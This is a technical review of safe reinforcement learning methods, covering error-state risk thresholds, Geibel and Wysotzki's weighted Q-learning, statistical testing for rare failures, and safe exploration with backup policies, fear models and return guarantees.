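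If Φ is the set of error states, the error-state risk of a state s under a policy π is

ρ^π(s) = P(S_t ∈ Φ for some t ≥ 0 | S_0 = s)

Error states are terminal, which means that the run ends as soon as the agent enters one. A task can also have safe terminal states, such as a goal. The risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a safe terminal state. In any other state, it is the average risk of the states that may come next:

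ρ^π(s) = E[ρ^π(S_{t+1}) | S_t = s]

Suppose a robot is crossing a ledge. At each step it falls with probability 0.02, reaches the far side with probability 0.18, and stays on the ledge with probability 0.8. Its risk ρ, the probability that it falls at some point during the crossing, satisfies ρ = 0.02 + 0.8ρ, so ρ = 0.1.

### The risk threshold

Geibel and Wysotzki keep this probability separate from the return, and they explain why using the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for it to include the harm from an explosion as well, for example when human lives are at stake. They also point out that if the designer gives explosions a large negative reward, the agent will generally avoid them, but the designer still won't know how likely an explosion is.

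They therefore ask for the policy with the highest value among those that satisfy

ρ^π(s) ≤ ω for every starting state s of interest

where ω is the risk threshold, the highest error-state risk the designer accepts. If there are several starting states, the agent maximises their average value, weighted by how often runs start in each. If even the safest policy has a risk above ω, the problem has no solution. Someone still has to decide what probability of an explosion is acceptable, but they can do so without saying how many tonnes of product an explosion is worth.

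Recent work uses a similar form. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) maximises value while keeping the probability of staying safe throughout a fixed-length run above a threshold. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) minimise cost while requiring a probability of at least p that the agent reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state. This requirement is stricter, because an agent that never moves may have no risk of reaching an error state but also never reaches the goal. When Pan and colleagues set p to 0 for a simulated hopping robot, it hardly moved.

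### Why the best policy may need a coin toss

In ordinary reinforcement learning, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This may not hold under a risk threshold or a limit on variance. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, give an example in which the agent can wait where it is or leave. If it leaves, it reaches the goal or an error state with equal probability. The designer allows a 0.1 probability of reaching the error state, so the agent does best by leaving in 20 per cent of runs and waiting forever in the rest.

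No deterministic policy does this, because it either always leaves or never does. Tossing a coin at every step doesn't work either, because an agent that leaves with a fixed probability at each step, however small, will eventually leave. The agent has to make one random choice at the start of the run and keep to it. Wagner and colleagues show that choosing at random between deterministic policies at the start is always enough when the agent maximises the probability of reaching a target while limiting the probability of entering a set of states to avoid. Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved a related result in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*. If value and risk have the same discount factor below 1, and there is one constraint and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

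The best policy can also depend on where the run started. Suppose runs start in A or B, and the only danger is in a third state, C. The agent passes through C in 10 per cent of runs from A and in all runs from B. In C it can act quickly, with a risk of 0.2, or carefully, with a risk of 0.01. If ω is 0.05, an agent that started in A can always act quickly in C, because its risk from A is only 0.02. An agent that started in B cannot always do so. A policy that depends only on the current state can't treat the two agents differently in C.

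This example also shows that the risk can exceed the threshold in the middle of a run. An agent that starts in A and reaches C faces a risk of 0.2, four times the threshold, but still satisfies the constraint. A designer who wants the limit to hold in C has to include C among the starting states.

Random policies can be hard to justify to users and regulators. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) mentions problems of accountability and explainability, for example in autonomous driving. But the same post shows that the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best random one, and that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a given set of limits is NP-hard. Geibel and Wysotzki nevertheless consider only deterministic policies that depend on the current state, for efficiency and to make the agent's behaviour predictable.

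### The weighted algorithm

The agent keeps two tables. Q(s, a) is the usual estimate of the return, and Q̄(s, a) is an estimate of the risk of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It chooses actions by a weighted score:

Q_ξ(s, a) = ξQ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)

The weight ξ is zero or positive and sets how much the return counts relative to the risk. Learning then goes as follows:

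1. The agent starts with ξ = 0, so the score is just minus the risk, and it learns a policy with the lowest risk it can find. If that risk is above ω, the designer knows that the threshold is probably out of reach.
2. After each step, the agent finds the action with the highest score in the next state. If two actions tie, it takes the one with the higher Q.
3. It updates both tables using that same action. Q moves towards the reward plus the discounted Q of the next action, as in Q-learning. Q̄ moves towards the risk of the next action, or towards 1 if the agent is in an error state.
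4. When the policy has become stable, the agent raises ξ by a small amount and goes on learning from the tables it already has.
5. It stops when the risk of some starting state rises above ω, and the designer uses the last policy that stayed within the threshold.

In the third step, both tables describe the same policy, so the designer can read off its return and its risk. Running Q-learning twice separately would instead find the highest return and the lowest risk, which would usually belong to different policies.

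The score cannot find every good policy, however. Suppose there are three deterministic policies, and ω is 0.08:

| Policy | Value | Risk | Score at ξ = 0.01 | Score at ξ = 0.02 | Score at ξ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Moderate | 7 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The moderate policy is the best of the three within the threshold, but it never has the highest score at any ξ. The agent therefore goes straight from the cautious policy to the fast one, finds that the fast one is too risky, and stops with a value of 5 instead of 7. Choosing randomly between the cautious and fast policies, with the fast one used in 60 per cent of runs, would do better still, giving a value of 8 and a risk of exactly 0.08. Maximising the score can't single out this mixture either, because every mixture of the two policies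 has the same score at ξ = 0.02, where they tie.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show that the problem is general, using an example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the desired policy. They instead make the weights part of the state, so that the agent can act differently as the weights change. Geibel and Wysotzki call their own method a heuristic and suggest that weights that differ from state to state might give better policies.

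### When learning converges

Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence only for part of this procedure. If ξ is fixed, there are finitely many states, and value and risk have the same discount factor, the agent learns an optimal policy for the weighted score. But the true risk is undiscounted, so the return has to be undiscounted too. Convergence then also requires that every policy eventually ends its runs, or that at least one does and every policy that doesn't incurs infinite costs.

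They conjecture that if the return is discounted and no state can occur twice in a run, learning converges, though possibly to a policy that is not optimal for the score. If states can recur, the policy may keep changing, because the agent's preferences shift as it moves. With γ = 0.9, an agent one step away from a state multiplies that state's value by 0.9 but counts its risk in full, so it prefers a more cautious action there than it will choose once it arrives. When the states form a loop, changing the action in one can change the best action in the others, which can in turn change the best action in the first.

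Even if the policy for each ξ converges, raising ξ may fail to find the best policy within the threshold, as happens in the table. When neural networks replace lookup tables, convergence itself is not guaranteed, although the designer can still test the final policy.

### Discounted risk

One way to prevent these oscillations is to discount the risk as well. If the agent enters an error state at step T, the run adds γ^T to the average instead of 1:

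ρ_γ(s) = ρ(s) × E[γ^T | the run ends in an error state]

Both criteria now have the same discount factor, so the convergence proof applies for any fixed ξ. But γ^T is at most 1, so the discounted risk never exceeds the true risk and is usually lower. For the robot on the ledge, γ = 0.9 gives ρ_γ = 0.9 × (0.02 + 0.8ρ_γ), or about 6.4 per cent, although the robot falls in 10 per cent of its crossings. The gap widens when accidents happen later, and an accident that is certain to happen after 50 steps has a discounted risk of only 0.5 per cent.

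Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk but using the true risk to decide when to stop raising ξ. The agent then needs a second risk estimate for each state. The threshold now applies to the true risk, but the agent still chooses its actions by the discounted risk, so it may delay an accident it could have avoided.

Discounted risk is the probability of reaching an error state if each step also had a 1 − γ chance of ending the run harmlessly. Geibel and Wysotzki think it may suit tasks that are long or never end, where errors in the near future matter more.

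Pan and colleagues encounter the same effect when they estimate the probability of reaching a goal safely. An agent that succeeds after T steps contributes only γ^T to the estimate, so success on a long task looks unlikely even if the agent nearly always succeeds. They correct for this by dividing the estimate by the average of γ^T over successful runs, which the agent learns from experience. On Frozen Lake, a small grid environment, the corrected estimate was much closer to the true probability.

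An agent becomes too cautious if it underestimates its probability of success and too bold if it underestimates its probability of error. A similar correction for error-state risk would require the average of γ^T over runs that end in an error, and a reasonably safe agent has few such runs to learn from. Pan and colleagues' uncorrected estimate was also a proven lower bound on the probability of success, but their corrected estimate is not.

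### The grid

The first test used the grid world mentioned earlier, in which only goals earned a reward and errors carried no penalty. The grid had 6 by 6 squares, and the 11 squares along the left and bottom edges were error states. One goal was in the corner farthest from these edges, and the other was diagonally next to the corner where they meet. Each move had a total probability of 0.21 of going in one of the three wrong directions, so an agent moving alongside an edge had a 7 per cent chance of slipping into an error state at each step. The discount factor was 0.9, and the threshold ω was 0.13 for every square outside the error states.

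With ξ = 0, the agent learned a policy that kept the risk from every starting square within the threshold, with an average value of 0.442. From some squares it walked to the more distant goal because the route was safer. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46, but two squares next to the edges had a risk above 0.13. Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two that also kept every square within the threshold.

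In the grid, the safest policy and the most valuable one differ in value by only about 4 per cent. An agent that enters an error state can no longer reach a goal, so maximising value already discourages errors. The grid shows that the algorithm can find a policy between the two extremes, but the trade-off there is small.

The convergence proof also does not cover the grid, because the return is discounted but the risk is not, and the agent can revisit squares. Learning still settled, which Geibel and Wysotzki attribute to the step size shrinking towards zero. A shrinking step size will eventually make almost any learner settle, so settling is weak evidence that the policy was optimal for its score. However, learning with the discounted risk produced the same policy.

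### The feed tank

The second test came from chemical engineering. A tank collects two random inflows and feeds a distillation column, which works best when the flow out of the tank stays at 0.8. The agent sets the outflow at each of 16 steps and is penalized by the squared difference between the outflow and 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4, and leaving the range from 0.25 to 0.75 is an error that ends the run.

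Value and risk conflict much more here than in the grid. An agent that always chooses 0.8 has a perfect return, whatever happens to the tank. But the inflow is high at first, and the average level would then rise to 0.74 after four steps. With the inflow's random variation, the tank would be over its limit in about 30 per cent of runs at that point. (Geibel and Wysotzki also tried the κ rule on this task, and the value of κ made no difference.)

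Li, Wendt and colleagues had already solved the problem by mathematical programming in *Optimal operation of distillation processes under uncertain inflows accumulated in a feed tank* (2002). Their method used the tank's equations and assumed normally distributed inflows, whereas the learning agent needed only simulated runs. Geibel and Wysotzki trained ten agents of each kind and tested every policy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the average total squared deviation from the ideal outflow (lower is better), with standard deviations across the ten agents in brackets.

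| Controller | Observes the tank level | 80% required reliability (ω = 0.2) | 90% required reliability (ω = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned | Yes | 0.00758 (0.00190) | 0.02 (0.00484) |
| Learned | No | 0.0104 (0.0003) | 0.0622 (0.0047) |

The agent that observed the level did better than Li and colleagues' method, with a deviation 38 per cent lower at 80 per cent reliability and 59 per cent lower at 90 per cent. But their method fixes all 16 outflows in advance, while this agent can react when the tank fills faster than expected. The fairer comparison is with the agent that could not see the level, whose deviation was 15 per cent lower than their method's at 80 per cent reliability but 29 per cent higher at 90 per cent. Most of the first agent's advantage therefore seems to come from seeing the level, although a benefit of learning is that the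 agent can use this information without a model of the inflows.

Even the small advantage at 80 per cent is uncertain. With 1,000 test runs and a true risk of 20 per cent, the estimated risk has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A policy slightly over the threshold could appear to be within it, and would have a lower deviation as a result of exceeding it.

The agent that could not observe the tank level also needed a larger state to predict its risk than to predict its return. It could predict its return from the time alone, because the reward depends only on its action. To predict its risk, it also had to remember all its previous outflows, which came to 15 past actions by the last step, because the tank is probably full if little has been let out. Even if a task's state is sufficient to predict return, it may lack information needed to predict risk, so a designer who adds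 error states to an existing task has to check this.

The inflows at neighbouring steps were strongly correlated, and an agent that also remembered the two previous levels did better at many values of ξ. In a harder version, the concentrations of two substances also had to stay within limits, and the inflow concentrations followed a distribution with two peaks. The lowest risk the agent reached was 0.062, so a designer would have learned at ξ = 0 that this agent couldn't provide 95 per cent reliability. Geibel and Wysotzki expected more observations to reduce this risk.

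### Severity, duration and the length of a run

Error-state risk counts all error states alike. If the designer marks both scratching a wall and hitting a person as errors, a robot that does the first in 5 per cent of runs has the same risk as one that does the second in 5 per cent of runs. The designer could distinguish them by using separate sets of error states with separate thresholds, but would need a separate risk table for each set. Geibel and Wysotzki discuss a similar approach, with a different threshold for each time step.

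The definition also ignores how long the agent stays in danger, because the run ends at the first error. In the tank, one moment slightly above the limit counts as much as a long overflow. That was right for the tank problem, where all that mattered was whether the level ever left its range, but it would be wrong for a patient whose blood pressure can safely be too high for a minute but not for an hour. *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints* (Geibel, 2006) describes methods that could cover such cases. Some limit the probability that a total over a single run, which could be the time spent in danger, exceeds a bound, and others limit the expected total.

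A threshold is also hard to interpret without the length of the run. If the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step, its risk is about 1 per cent over 100 steps, 63 per cent over 10,000, and 100 per cent in a task that never ends. Discounting or a fixed horizon can address this. *RECREG* (2026) learns the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, with an update much like Q-learning's, and allows an action only if this probability is below a threshold.

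### Rare errors

In the comparisons Geibel and Wysotzki reported, the thresholds were 10 per cent or more, so errors were frequent enough to learn from. Many real tasks would need a threshold hundreds or thousands of times lower, and the risk table then becomes very unreliable. If an action leads directly to an error once in 10,000 tries and the step size is 0.1, the estimate stays at 0 until the first error, then jumps to 0.1, which is 1,000 times too high. After another 66 tries without an error, it has fallen below the true value again. A much smaller step size would make the estimate steadier, but the agent would still have to cause several errors before it could estimate how common they were.

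Wagner and colleagues' results indicate roughly how much data this takes in the worst case. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning a policy whose probabilities are within ε of the designer's requirements takes about B/ε² samples of each action in each state. B is an upper bound on the average time before a run settles into its long-term behaviour. With ε = 0.0001, each action in each state needs about 100 million times B samples. Wagner and colleagues assume a simulator that can start from any state on demand, and prove that no algorithm can do much better on all problems.

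Testing a finished policy is cheaper but still expensive. If the true risk is p, the probability of seeing no error in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. To support the statement that p is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the designer needs enough runs for this probability to fall to 5 per cent at p = 0.0001:

n = log 0.05 / log 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So the agent has to complete almost 30,000 runs without a single error, which takes three weeks of continuous testing at one minute per run. Confidence of 99 per cent requires 46,050 runs without an error. If one error occurs, 95 per cent confidence requires about 47,400 runs in total. After n runs without an error, the upper bound on the risk at 95 per cent confidence is approximately 3/n. The exact formula is better for small tests, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, gives bounds of 13.9 per cent after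 20 runs without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50. The best tank controllers never broke a limit in 1,000 test runs each, which by the same reasoning shows only that their risk is below about 0.3 per cent.

A policy whose risk is only just below 1 in 10,000 would also usually fail this test, because it has a 95 per cent chance of at least one error in that many runs. To pass nine times out of ten, a policy needs a true risk of about 1 in 284,000.

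These figures hold only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses exact bounds of this kind to certify policies, draws a new starting state and new noise for every run. If the agent keeps learning during the test, its policy changes and the earlier runs no longer count as evidence about the current policy.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and fell about once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall, more than the agent had used for its whole training. In random tests of 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell, so the tests could not show which of those 36 was the safest.

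Uesato and colleagues solved this by testing difficult situations more often. Agents fall much more often early in training, so they used those early falls to train a network that predicts which starting positions are dangerous. They then tested the final agent mostly from such positions and corrected for this by giving falls from them less weight. If a position comes up 100 times as often in the test as in normal use, a fall from it counts as one hundredth of a fall. To get within a factor of three of the true risk with 95 per cent reliability, this method needed 15,000 runs, while random testing needed 510,000. In a driving simulator, it needed 750 instead of 11,000.

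Uesato and colleagues choose only the starting positions, but in a long task the danger may come from random events during the run. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, therefore also adjust those events, depending on the current state. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) estimates the probability that a given policy enters a chosen set of states, which is the quantity Geibel defined, and trains an adversary to make the policy enter them more often.

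The correction keeps such estimates right on average, provided that the test can still reach every situation in which the agent fails. With a limited number of runs, though, the estimates will often be too low if the final agent fails in ways that its earlier versions did not, because the test will seldom try the situations that cause those new failures.

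## Choosing the set of error states and avoiding it during learning

An agent can't estimate its risk of entering an error state until someone has specified which states count as errors. Geibel and Wysotzki could base theirs on the task, using the edges of a grid or the limits of a tank, but few real environments have such clear limits. If the set is incomplete, the agent may even favour routes with unlisted dangers. Suppose a robot meets a listed hazard in 2 per cent of runs on one route and an unlisted hazard in 5 per cent of runs on another. With a risk threshold of 1 per cent, the robot rejects the first route and takes the second, because it estimates the second route's risk as 0.

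An agent that learns which states are errors by entering them causes harm while it learns. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, ran Geibel and Wysotzki's method on several harder tasks, starting from a policy that did not fail. On a simulated helicopter, the agent needed about 3,000 episodes to learn the risk function, and crashes became much rarer only after that. Learning the risk function for balancing a pole took about 6,000 episodes. In a business simulator, where the error was bankruptcy, the agent never went bankrupt often enough to learn the risk. García and Fernández had to adapt the method to continuous actions, so these results may understate how well it works.

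To do better, the agent needs to start with some other knowledge, such as a safe controller or a place it can always return to.

### Fatal transitions and backup policies

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward to identify harm. They call a transition fatal if its reward is below a threshold τ, and classify states by working backwards from there:

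- A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition will never follow.
- A state is critical if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that could cause a fatal transition or lead to a supercritical state.
- All other states are safe.

The test problem was a simplified gas turbine. At each step, the agent can raise or lower the fuel level f by 0.05, or hold it steady. More fuel gives more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. Each step multiplies the humming by 2f, so it grows whenever f is above 0.5.

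Suppose the fuel level is 0.9 and the humming is 4. The reward for reaching this state is about 2.7, more than twice the average of 1.166 under the best policy. But even if the agent lowers the fuel at every step from here, the humming rises to 6.8 and then to 10.9. The reward for the second step is about −2, below the threshold of −1, so the initial state is supercritical despite its high reward.

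To recognise such states in advance, the agent learns a safety function. For each state and action, this estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the agent takes the action and then switches to a backup policy, which leads it back to a known safe area. A plant that already runs often has a controller that can serve as the backup. Otherwise the agent can learn one from recorded data with the equation

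Q_min(s, a) = min_{s′} min[ R(s, a, s′), max_{a′} Q_min(s′, a′) ]

This is a worst-case rule like Heger's, but it tracks the lowest single reward instead of the lowest return.

Hans and colleagues tested two backup policies, one written by hand and one learned from 324 recorded transitions, and the agent explored safely with both. With the learned backup, it rejected some actions unnecessarily and explored a smaller area, but the data from either experiment were enough to find a policy with the optimal average reward.

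The turbine is deterministic, however, and the definitions work poorly in random environments because they count an action as fatal if it has any chance of causing a fatal transition. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, a series of slips could carry the agent from any square to an edge, so every square would be supercritical. The definitions also require harmful transitions to have lower rewards. Errors in the same grid carried no penalty, so no reward threshold could identify them.

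### Known and unknown states

García and Fernández treat a state as risky if it is far from anything the agent has experienced, so they don't need a list of errors or a reward that identifies them. The agent stores cases, each consisting of a state, an action and a value. The risk of a state is 0 if the nearest stored state is within a distance θ, and 1 otherwise. They set θ to the average distance between one state and the next when a baseline policy controls the system. This risk measures the agent's ignorance, so an unknown state may turn out to be harmless.

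The baseline policy must be safe, but it can be far from optimal. The agent first learns to copy this policy, adding a case whenever it reaches an unknown state. For the helicopter, a copy made by recording everything the baseline did still crashed continuously after 100 episodes and 600,000 stored cases.

Once the copy is safe, the agent tries to improve on it. In known states, it adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action. In unknown states, the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a known state. The agent learns only from episodes with a total reward close to the best so far, and it replaces a stored action only if the new one produced a positive TD error.

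The designer chooses how much danger to accept by setting the noise level, σ. Over 5,000 helicopter episodes with σ = 0.0009, the agent never crashed, and its average loss per episode was about 36,000, compared with 78,000 for the baseline. With σ = 0.009, the loss fell to about 15,000, but the helicopter sometimes crashed. Raising σ further caused more crashes without improving the reward. An evolutionary method that had won a 2009 helicopter competition lost slightly less, about 14,300 per episode, but crashed significantly more often. In a car-parking task, the noise level with the highest total reward caused an average of 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts.

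The protection also depends on the environment staying the same. When García and Fernández tripled the noise in the car's steering after the agent had copied the baseline, the car collided repeatedly even with σ = 0. They acknowledge that the agent will often enter error states while exploring if those states lie directly beyond the edge of the known region.

### Learning to fear a catastrophe

An agent may repeat accidents it has already had. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this problem in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network for Q-learning. As the agent improves, it has fewer accidents, so they make up less of its training data. The network then forgets them, and the policy can drift back towards them. A large negative reward does not solve this, because the agent forgets the penalty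 along with the accident.

They demonstrated the problem with a player on a hill who can move left or right. The reward is the player's height, but going too far in either direction means falling off. The network quickly learned to avoid the edges, but with further training its policy collapsed into always moving right, towards the higher reward and over the edge.

Their remedy requires only that the designer can recognise a catastrophe after it has happened. When one occurs, the agent stores the last k states before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode in a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model F, learns to tell the two kinds apart from equal numbers of each. The agent never discards the danger states, so they stay in the training data however rare accidents become. The target for the Q-learning update becomes

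R_{t+1} + γ max_{a′} Q(S_{t+1}, a′) − λF(S_{t+1})

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Oversampling past catastrophes without a fear model did not help. In a pole-balancing task, some agents still failed often when the number of steps k was 5, because the model predicted danger too late to correct the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore used k = 20. They also tested the fear model on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, and it raised the reward in all of them. In Seaquest, though, the agent lost lives about as often as before.

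They describe F as the probability of an imminent catastrophe, but training on balanced data inflates it. Suppose danger states make up 1 per cent of the agent's experience, and a particular state precedes a catastrophe one time in ten. Sampling danger and safe states equally multiplies the odds of danger by 99, from 1:9 to 11:1, so a well-trained model would give this state a score of about 0.92. The score may be useful as a warning signal, but a designer can't compare it with a risk threshold.

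Lipton and colleagues also proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear model is accurate, the fear penalty reduces the average reward per step by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a danger state. With λ = 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. On the hill they used λ = 40, so the bound reaches 1, the full range of the reward, when ε is only 0.025. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the best policy is rarely in a danger state. The agent also still has to experience some catastrophes before the fear model can learn from them.

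### Requiring a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces the list of bad states with a condition that the agent can return home. Most guarantees for exploration assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. This assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because it cannot get back into the air by itself afterward.

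Suppose someone may recall the agent at a random time T. A policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy π_r for which

E[P(the agent reaches s₀ from S_T under π_r)] ≥ δ

where s₀ is the home state. The average covers both the randomness of the environment and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works.

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that a list of safe states cannot replace this condition, because safety also depends on what the agent does in each state and how often. In their example, two policies pass through the same state. One is safe at level 0.8, while the other keeps choosing an action there that eventually leads into a trap. Removing the state to exclude the unsafe policy would also exclude the safe one.

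They also show why the agent can't simply plan with its average model of the environment. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is either always open or always locked, and the agent considers both equally likely. The average model treats this uncertainty as randomness in each attempt to open the door. Each attempt then succeeds half the time, so ten attempts have a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The true chance of getting home is 50 per cent, however often the agent tries.

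Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforce a stricter one that is easier to compute. They use the average model but subtract a penalty wherever the transition probabilities are uncertain. The agent first finds the best way home from every state, then the best exploration policy that keeps the penalised probability of return above δ. The stricter condition can rule out safe policies. In one small grid, the method overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

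They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much each rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the reduction in the entropy of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
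|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average model did equally badly, even with a required probability of 0.98. Among the constrained rovers, the one with the loosest requirement learned most, but that requirement allowed a 30 per cent chance of losing the vehicle, which few operators would accept.

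Later methods reduced the computation and explored more. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a small set of states known to be safe and expands it cautiously, with similar guarantees that the agent can return. On Martian terrain, *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) certified 1,979 states as safe with no violations, while an earlier method certified 674 with one violation.

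Being able to return does not prevent every kind of harm, since a robot that knocks someone over can still drive home. Some tasks also require irreversible actions, such as delivering a parcel. Moldovan and Abbeel's framework can also limit the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, but then the designer again has to specify which states are safe.

### Estimating risk while learning

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues assume that the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, as a robot with sensors often can, but does not know where its actions lead. They object to García and Fernández's distance measure because neighbouring states can differ greatly in safety.

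Their agent counts the outcomes of each action and uses the counts to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next m steps, assuming that it takes the safest available actions after the first. It also estimates the variance of this risk, which reflects its ignorance of the transition probabilities. It then calculates an upper limit on the risk:

Φ = mean + √(variance × C/(1 − C))

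If the agent's estimates of the mean and variance of the risk are right, Cantelli's inequality lets it be confident at level C that the risk is at most Φ. Suppose the estimated risk of an action has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.01. At 90 per cent confidence, Φ is 0.035, so an agent that accepts a risk of at most 0.01 refuses the action. If no action is acceptable, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

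The required confidence C falls as the agent visits a state more often. As C approaches 0, Φ approaches the mean of 0.005, and the agent may take the action. But C depends on visits to the state, not on how often the agent has tried the action, so the agent may accept an action about which it has learned nothing new.

Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge and slipped in 4 per cent of its moves. It looked two steps ahead. The results, averaged over ten agents, depend strongly on what the agent believed at the start:

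| Initial belief about where actions lead | Accepted risk | Episodes | Crossings | Unsafe entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformative | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weakly informative | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

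A strict limit did not help the agent with the uninformative belief. Near danger, it judged every action too risky and picked one at random. If that action did no harm, the agent judged it the safest from then on and never tried another. In one experiment, the agent kept choosing to stay where it was until it slipped.

The weakly informative belief was safer than the accurate one because it overestimated the chance of slipping in a particular direction. It put that chance at 6.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent, so the agent stayed a square farther from the edge. This advantage did not carry over to a version with diagonal moves, where the same belief and limit led to only 17.6 crossings and 14.5 unsafe entries in 500 episodes.

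The limit also applies to each decision, not to the whole run. If each of the 22 steps in the shortest crossing carried a 1 per cent risk, the agent would enter an unsafe state in about 20 per cent of runs.

### Conservative policies and learned models

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also uses a backup policy. The agent starts with this conservative policy, which comes from recorded data or a simulator, and learns a model of the environment that includes the model's own uncertainty. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking that action and then following the conservative policy. The estimate is higher where the model is uncertain. If the total reaches the safety budget, the agent switches to the conservative policy.

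Suppose the budget is 5, the agent has incurred a cost of 2, and the pessimistic estimate for an action is 3.5. The total of 5.5 is over budget, so the agent falls back. If more data later reduce the estimate to 2.5, it can take the action.

The agent trains its own policy inside the learned model, where a run ends whenever the conservative policy would take over. The final reward is a low estimate of what the conservative policy would earn from that point. This gives the agent an incentive to find better behaviour that doesn't trigger the conservative policy.

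Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent keeps its expected cost within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that the conservative policy is safe from the start. They report better safety and performance than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks, and also tested the method on physical hardware.

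Other recent methods rely on similar prior knowledge. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) learns from a policy that stays within a predefined safe set, although in practice the method allows the policy a small probability of leaving it. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) reports no violations by its final policies in two simulated tasks, but in both the agent has an emergency action that always keeps it safe. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), the agent trains entirely inside a learned simulator, so it enters no real unsafe states during training. In one driving task, an ordinary algorithm that trained in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe.

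All methods that explore safely in the real environment confine the agent to a region they consider safe. As *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes, the agent then collects no data outside that region and cannot learn directly what is there. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action may look dangerous only because the agent has rarely tried it. A strict limit during training can therefore keep the agent from finding a faster route, or even a safer one.

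### Forms of safety constraint

"Avoiding" error states can mean several things, even when the set is complete. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected return while keeping some measure of a cost c(s, a) within a limit. The designer can represent error states by setting the cost to 1 in them and 0 elsewhere.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common constraints. The main differences are in what the limit applies to:

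| What the designer limits | Condition |
|---|---|
| Probability of ever entering the set | P(S_t ∈ Φ for some t) ≤ ω |
| Expected cumulative cost | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d |
| Expected cost at every step | E[c_t] ≤ d_t for every t |
| Cumulative cost, with certainty | P(Σ γ^t c_t ≤ d) = 1 |
| Cost at every step, with certainty | P(c_t ≤ d_t) = 1 for every t |

Here Φ is the set of error states, c_t is the cost at step t, and d and d_t are limits. A limit that changes over time can represent a speed limit that changes along a road.

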